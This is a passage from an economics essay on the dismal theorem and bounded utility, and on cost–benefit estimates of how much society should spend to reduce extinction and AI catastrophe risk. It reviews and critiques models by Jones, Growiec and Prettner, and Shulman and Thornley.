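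With risk aversion of 1 and future welfare discounted at 1% a year, the index was about 9 in DICE, 3.5 in PAGE and 0.6 in FUND. Discounting at 3% raised FUND's index to about 3.5. Anthoff and Tol attribute the gap between DICE and FUND mainly to the form of the damages. DICE takes a percentage of output, which always leaves some output, while FUND subtracts damages from income and can reduce it to zero. PAGE also subtracts damages, but its uncertain parameters have upper limits. For previously published estimates, the index was between about 1.1 and 1.2, too close to 1 to rule out an infinite mean.

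The results depend largely on how modellers chose to represent extreme damage. Even an infinite social cost of carbon would be the price of only the first tonne.

Later work has mostly narrowed the conditions under which this problem arises. Hwang, Tol and Hofkes (2016) found in *Fat-tailed risk about climate change and climate policy* that emissions control may keep the carbon tax bounded under conditions such as limited warming, low risk aversion, low damage or bounded utility. The first three correspond closely to the terms in Millner's inequality. Learning also helps. Hwang, Reynès and Tol found in *The effect of learning on climate policy under fat-tailed risk* that a decision maker who can expect to learn about climate sensitivity cuts emissions less than one who can't, and that the difference grows with the strength of the tail effect.

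### Changing the utility function

Millner prefers to drop the assumption that ruin is infinitely bad. Pindyck takes a similar view in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, arguing that unbounded marginal utility "makes little sense". Pindyck shows that when marginal utility is bounded, a thin-tailed distribution can even justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

Millner uses a smooth function rather than a sudden cutoff, with marginal utility proportional to (ν + C/η)^(−η). The parameter ν (nu) keeps marginal utility finite at zero consumption. As ν shrinks to zero, the function approaches Weitzman's. In Millner's example, with η = 4 and a very fat tail, E[M] falls by a factor of about 100 million as ν rises from 0.001 to 1, then hardly changes as ν rises further.

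Millner suggests that values above 1 might therefore be a good choice. They make the calculation stable, but they place strangely little extra weight on consumption for people who are ruined. With η = 4 and ν = 1, an extra unit is worth only 2.4 times as much to people who have nothing as to people with today's consumption.

Millner also claims that any bound on utility, however low, completely removes the dismal theorem's effect on policy choice. The claim rests on a theorem by the economist Graciela Chichilnisky, which implies that when utility is bounded, sufficiently improbable events can't reverse the ranking of two policies. But how improbable they must be depends on the policies and the utility function. With the bound, the infinity is gone and a best amount of spending always exists, but it can still depend heavily on ν. In the uniform example with proportional protection and η =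 3, optimal spending is 74% of present consumption when ν is 0.001, 51% when it is 0.01, 20% when it is 0.1, and zero when it is 1.

Asking people about their attitudes to risk may not be enough to determine ν. Millner shows that if these attitudes vary enough, the sum of everyone's utility can have no lower bound, even though each person's utility has one. A very small number of extremely risk-averse people can produce this result, and a survey or an existing spending decision would probably miss them. Millner concludes that the theorem is really about how a society should value a catastrophe, a question previously settled by using a standard utility function chosen for mathematical convenience.

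## Spending against human extinction and AI catastrophe

People who have lost 99% of their consumption are still alive, and a sure transfer would help them a great deal. After extinction, nobody is left to receive a transfer. Saving for the future therefore returns nothing in the outcome that matters most, so spending can help only by making extinction less likely.

Let δ(x) be the probability of extinction when people spend x. Let V be the total utility of the future if humanity survives, with extinction as zero. One more unit of spending is then worth

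−δ′(x) × βV,

which is the fall in the probability times the discounted value of the future. If V is finite, this is an ordinary finite number. For instance, if the future is worth 100 years of today's consumption, lowering the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth a tenth of a year's consumption. Marginal utility near zero consumption, which caused the trouble in the dismal theorem, doesn't come into it.

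The infinity comes back if V is infinite. Growiec and Prettner (2026) point out in *The Economics of p(doom)* that, without discounting, a future in which humans never go extinct has infinite value. Fast growth can also make V infinite, even with discounting. With η = 0.7 and consumption growing at 30% a year, as it might if AI automated the whole economy, V is infinite unless the discount rate is above 9%. Every policy that leaves some chance of survival then has infinite expected welfare, so expected welfare can't be used to rank a 1% risk of extinction above a 50% risk.

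A small constant risk of extinction from other causes can make V finite again. If humanity has a one-in-10,000 chance of going extinct each year, its expected remaining lifespan is 10,000 years, and V is finite as long as utility per year has an upper limit. Treating extinction as infinitely bad, as in Nordhaus's asteroid example, would bring the infinity back for a different reason.

### Weitzman on other catastrophes

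In 2009 Weitzman listed several disasters that might be as bad as the worst climate change: biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, strangelets (a hypothetical form of matter), pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems". He accepted that each might deserve its own application of the dismal theorem, but thought that none was nearly as critical as climate change. He called this judgment "perhaps little more than raw intuition".

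Weitzman discussed only two of the alternatives in detail, genetically modified crops and asteroid strikes. He thought the crops were unlikely to overrun wild species because natural selection had already acted on countless mutations. Astronomers know a lot about asteroids' orbits and past collisions. He put the chance of a climate cataclysm within two centuries at very roughly 1%, about 10,000 times the chance of a large asteroid strike.

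Weitzman said nothing more about computers, but his test was how much we can learn about the extremes from prior knowledge and past data. By that test, AI looks more like climate change than like asteroids, because there are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a frequency. This makes the probability of catastrophe hard to estimate, but it doesn't make reducing that probability infinitely valuable.

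### Jones's model of AI risk

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied ordinary welfare economics to this problem. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, supposes that people have income y, spend x on reducing the risk, and consume the rest. The risk arrives once, at the end of a period of perhaps ten years. People choose x to maximize

u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))βV.

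At the best amount, the marginal utility of consumption equals the marginal benefit of lowering the risk:

u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV.

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c)c turns this into a formula for s, the share of income to spend:

s/(1 − s) = κ × δ(x) × βV/(u′(c)c).

Here κ is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The second factor is the risk itself, and the third is the value of people's remaining lives in multiples of their consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, which is roughly 180 times average annual consumption. Jones suggests that κ is at least 0.01 and the risk at least 1%, which gives

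0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

In the full model, Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk. Spending one year's entire GDP would remove a quarter of the risk, and each further dollar does less than the one before. With η = 2 and no weight on future generations, optimal spending in the March 2025 draft is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk is small or hard to reduce. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios considered.

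The draft's calculation wrongly compares the benefit of ten years' spending with the lost utility of a single year. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP. It lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only 0.4 years of GDP at the draft's discounted value of life (about 122 years of consumption). Jones's introduction spreads the willingness to pay over 10 to 20 years, but the model leaves out this step. The 1.8% is likewise a share of one year's consumption, or 0.18% a year over a decade.

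The table shows the effect of counting all ten years of cost. Its figures are percentages of GDP per year for ten years, calculated with Jones's other baseline assumptions and without discounting within the decade.

| Starting risk | Optimal spending, draft's formula | Optimal spending, all ten years' cost | Most people would pay to remove the avoidable half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 0% | 6% |
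| 2% | 23% | 0% | 11% |
| 5% | 33% | 8% | 23% |
| 10% | 40% | 16% | 38% |

In every row, the draft's "optimal" amount is more than people would pay to remove all of the avoidable risk, which can't be right. Counting the full cost reduces spending to zero or almost zero in all the cases in the draft's main table that ignore future generations. Giving weight to one future generation, as Jones does in another case, raises spending to about 3%.

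This doesn't undermine the method or show that AI risk deserves no money. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At those levels of risk, recommended spending under the corrected model is still 8% to 16% of GDP a year.

### Growiec and Prettner's willingness to pay

Growiec and Prettner ask how much of its consumption a benevolent planner would give up, every year forever, to eliminate AI extinction risk. With η = 1, growth of 30% a year and a discount rate of 3%, the planner would give up 87.5% to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. It would give up 25% to avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction after 50 years. This second figure is at least 10% for every growth and discount rate they try. With η above 1, they find that the planner would give up almost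 everything or prefer not to build the AI at all.

These figures, like those in the last column of the table, are for maximum willingness to pay. Growiec and Prettner's model can't be used to calculate optimal spending, because it has no variable for how much risk a given amount of spending removes. They nevertheless conclude from the model that society's underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". That may be true, but a high willingness to pay isn't enough to establish it. Weitzman made the same point in 2009, writing that a willingness to pay close to 100% of consumption did not mean that society should spend 100%.

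The percentages are also less strange than they look, at least for η = 1. Consumption growing at 30% a year rises eightfold in seven years, so a planner who gives up 87.5% of it is back at today's level by then.

The results for higher η are harder to defend because they depend on the consumption level at which Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero. Their percentages imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level, at which life is no better than death. With η = 1, a year of life is then worth about 11 years' consumption, not far from the 4.5 years implied by Jones's figures (180 years of consumption for 40 years of life). With η = 2, it is worth about 47,000 years' consumption, and even without growth, people would give up 99.8% of their consumption to escape a 1% risk of extinction.

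In Weitzman's terms, this is a λ of about 47,000, compared with his rough figures of 100 for an individual life and 1,000 for civilisation. So his worry about λ applies here too, although every quantity in the calculation is finite.

### Ordinary cost–benefit analysis

Governments can justify spending to prevent catastrophes without an estimate of V that includes all future generations. Shulman and Thornley argue this in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, using the methods that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They consider nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that kill at least 5 billion people. They use published estimates to put the average American's chance of dying in one of these over the next decade at about 1%.

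Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose a package of measures that includes vaccine research, monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive.

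This shows that the package is better than nothing, but a larger or smaller one might be better still. Shulman and Thornley recommend funding every measure that passes a cost–benefit test. To find the best total, analysts would have to test each measure assuming the others are already in place, because the effects of measures often overlap. In one of their examples, the risk from engineered pathogens is 1%, and safer research and better monitoring would each halve it. The first measure adopted would reduce the risk by half a percentage point, and the second by only a quarter of a point.

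They also warn against one common argument from the value of future generations. If the loss of all future people is overwhelmingly bad, the argument implies that governments should impose extreme costs on the present for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would never accept. For example, in Jones's model with all ten years of cost included and a 1% starting risk, making V a thousand times larger raises optimal spending from zero to 60% of GDP, and making V a million times larger raises it to 96%. As V grows without limit, the optimum approaches spending everything, as it did in the dismal case of Millner's model.

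Andrew Leigh, an Australian economist and government minister, discussed the limits of cost–benefit analysis in a May 2026 lecture, *The economics of human extinction*, published on the Australian Treasury's website. Leigh describes extinction as a "survival term" in the welfare calculation switching permanently from one to zero, whereas ordinary disasters only lower consumption for a time. Expected-value calculations are harder to apply when nobody can specify the probabilities, but Leigh argues that abandoning cost–benefit analysis would remove a disciplined way to think about the size of the loss.

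Leigh also says that uncertainty is a reason to put more weight on prevention, because humanity couldn't learn from its own extinction. Under expected utility, uncertainty alone isn't a reason to do so. A programme that is equally likely to lower the risk by 0.2 percentage points or not at all is worth as much as one that lowers it by 0.1 points for certain. Accounting for uncertainty strengthens the case for prevention only if it raises the average estimate of what prevention would achieve, as it would if analysts had been ignoring the worst scenarios.

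### Does Horowitz and Lange's argument carry over?

Jones's draft, Leigh, Growiec and Prettner, and Shulman and Thornley don't cite Horowitz and Lange's reply, so applying it to extinction is an inference. Of these, only Leigh cites Weitzman, noting that Jones's result doesn't rely on the dismal theorem.

Horowitz and Lange's distinction between the value of the first unit and the best total amount also applies to spending against extinction, but their reason for expecting the best amount to be finite does not, because it relies on transfers that are certain. In Jones's model, optimal spending stays moderate because V is finite and because further spending has less and less effect on the risk.

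The inference also requires that policy comes in degrees. A complete ban on a technology is all or nothing, so an analyst has to ask whether its total benefit exceeds its total cost. With a delay, which can last six months or six years, the question is when another month stops being worth it. Many safety measures are like the delay, but some may do nothing until they reach a certain size. For example, a monitoring system that covers half the laboratories might just move dangerous work to the other half. The first dollar spent on such a measure may be worthless even though the whole programme is worth buying, so an analyst has to compare total benefit with total cost.

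A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows by how much spending would reduce the risk. Jones assumes an effect and varies it, but has no data from which to estimate it. In the corrected model, spending becomes worthwhile once the starting risk is above about 2.4% if spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk. The threshold is about 0.7% if it would remove 90%, and about 16% if it would remove only 10%. Some expert estimates of AI risk are below 0.7%, and others are above 16%.

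Shulman and Thornley are far more optimistic than Jones about how much spending can lower the risk. Their $400 billion is about 1.4% of a year's US GDP. In Jones's baseline, spending that much would lower the risk by about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of what Shulman and Thornley assume. Some of the gap arises because they cover three kinds of catastrophe, and because preventing 5 billion deaths may be easier than preventing extinction. But neither figure comes from observing a programme that lowered the risk.

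Spending could also increase the risk. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* asked how much risk reduction a dollar buys in Jones's analysis, and worried about the effect of suddenly spending $100 billion a year. The commenter noted that people who work on AI risk often accuse each other of increasing it. If a programme has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected benefit is a fifth of what it would be if it were sure to work.
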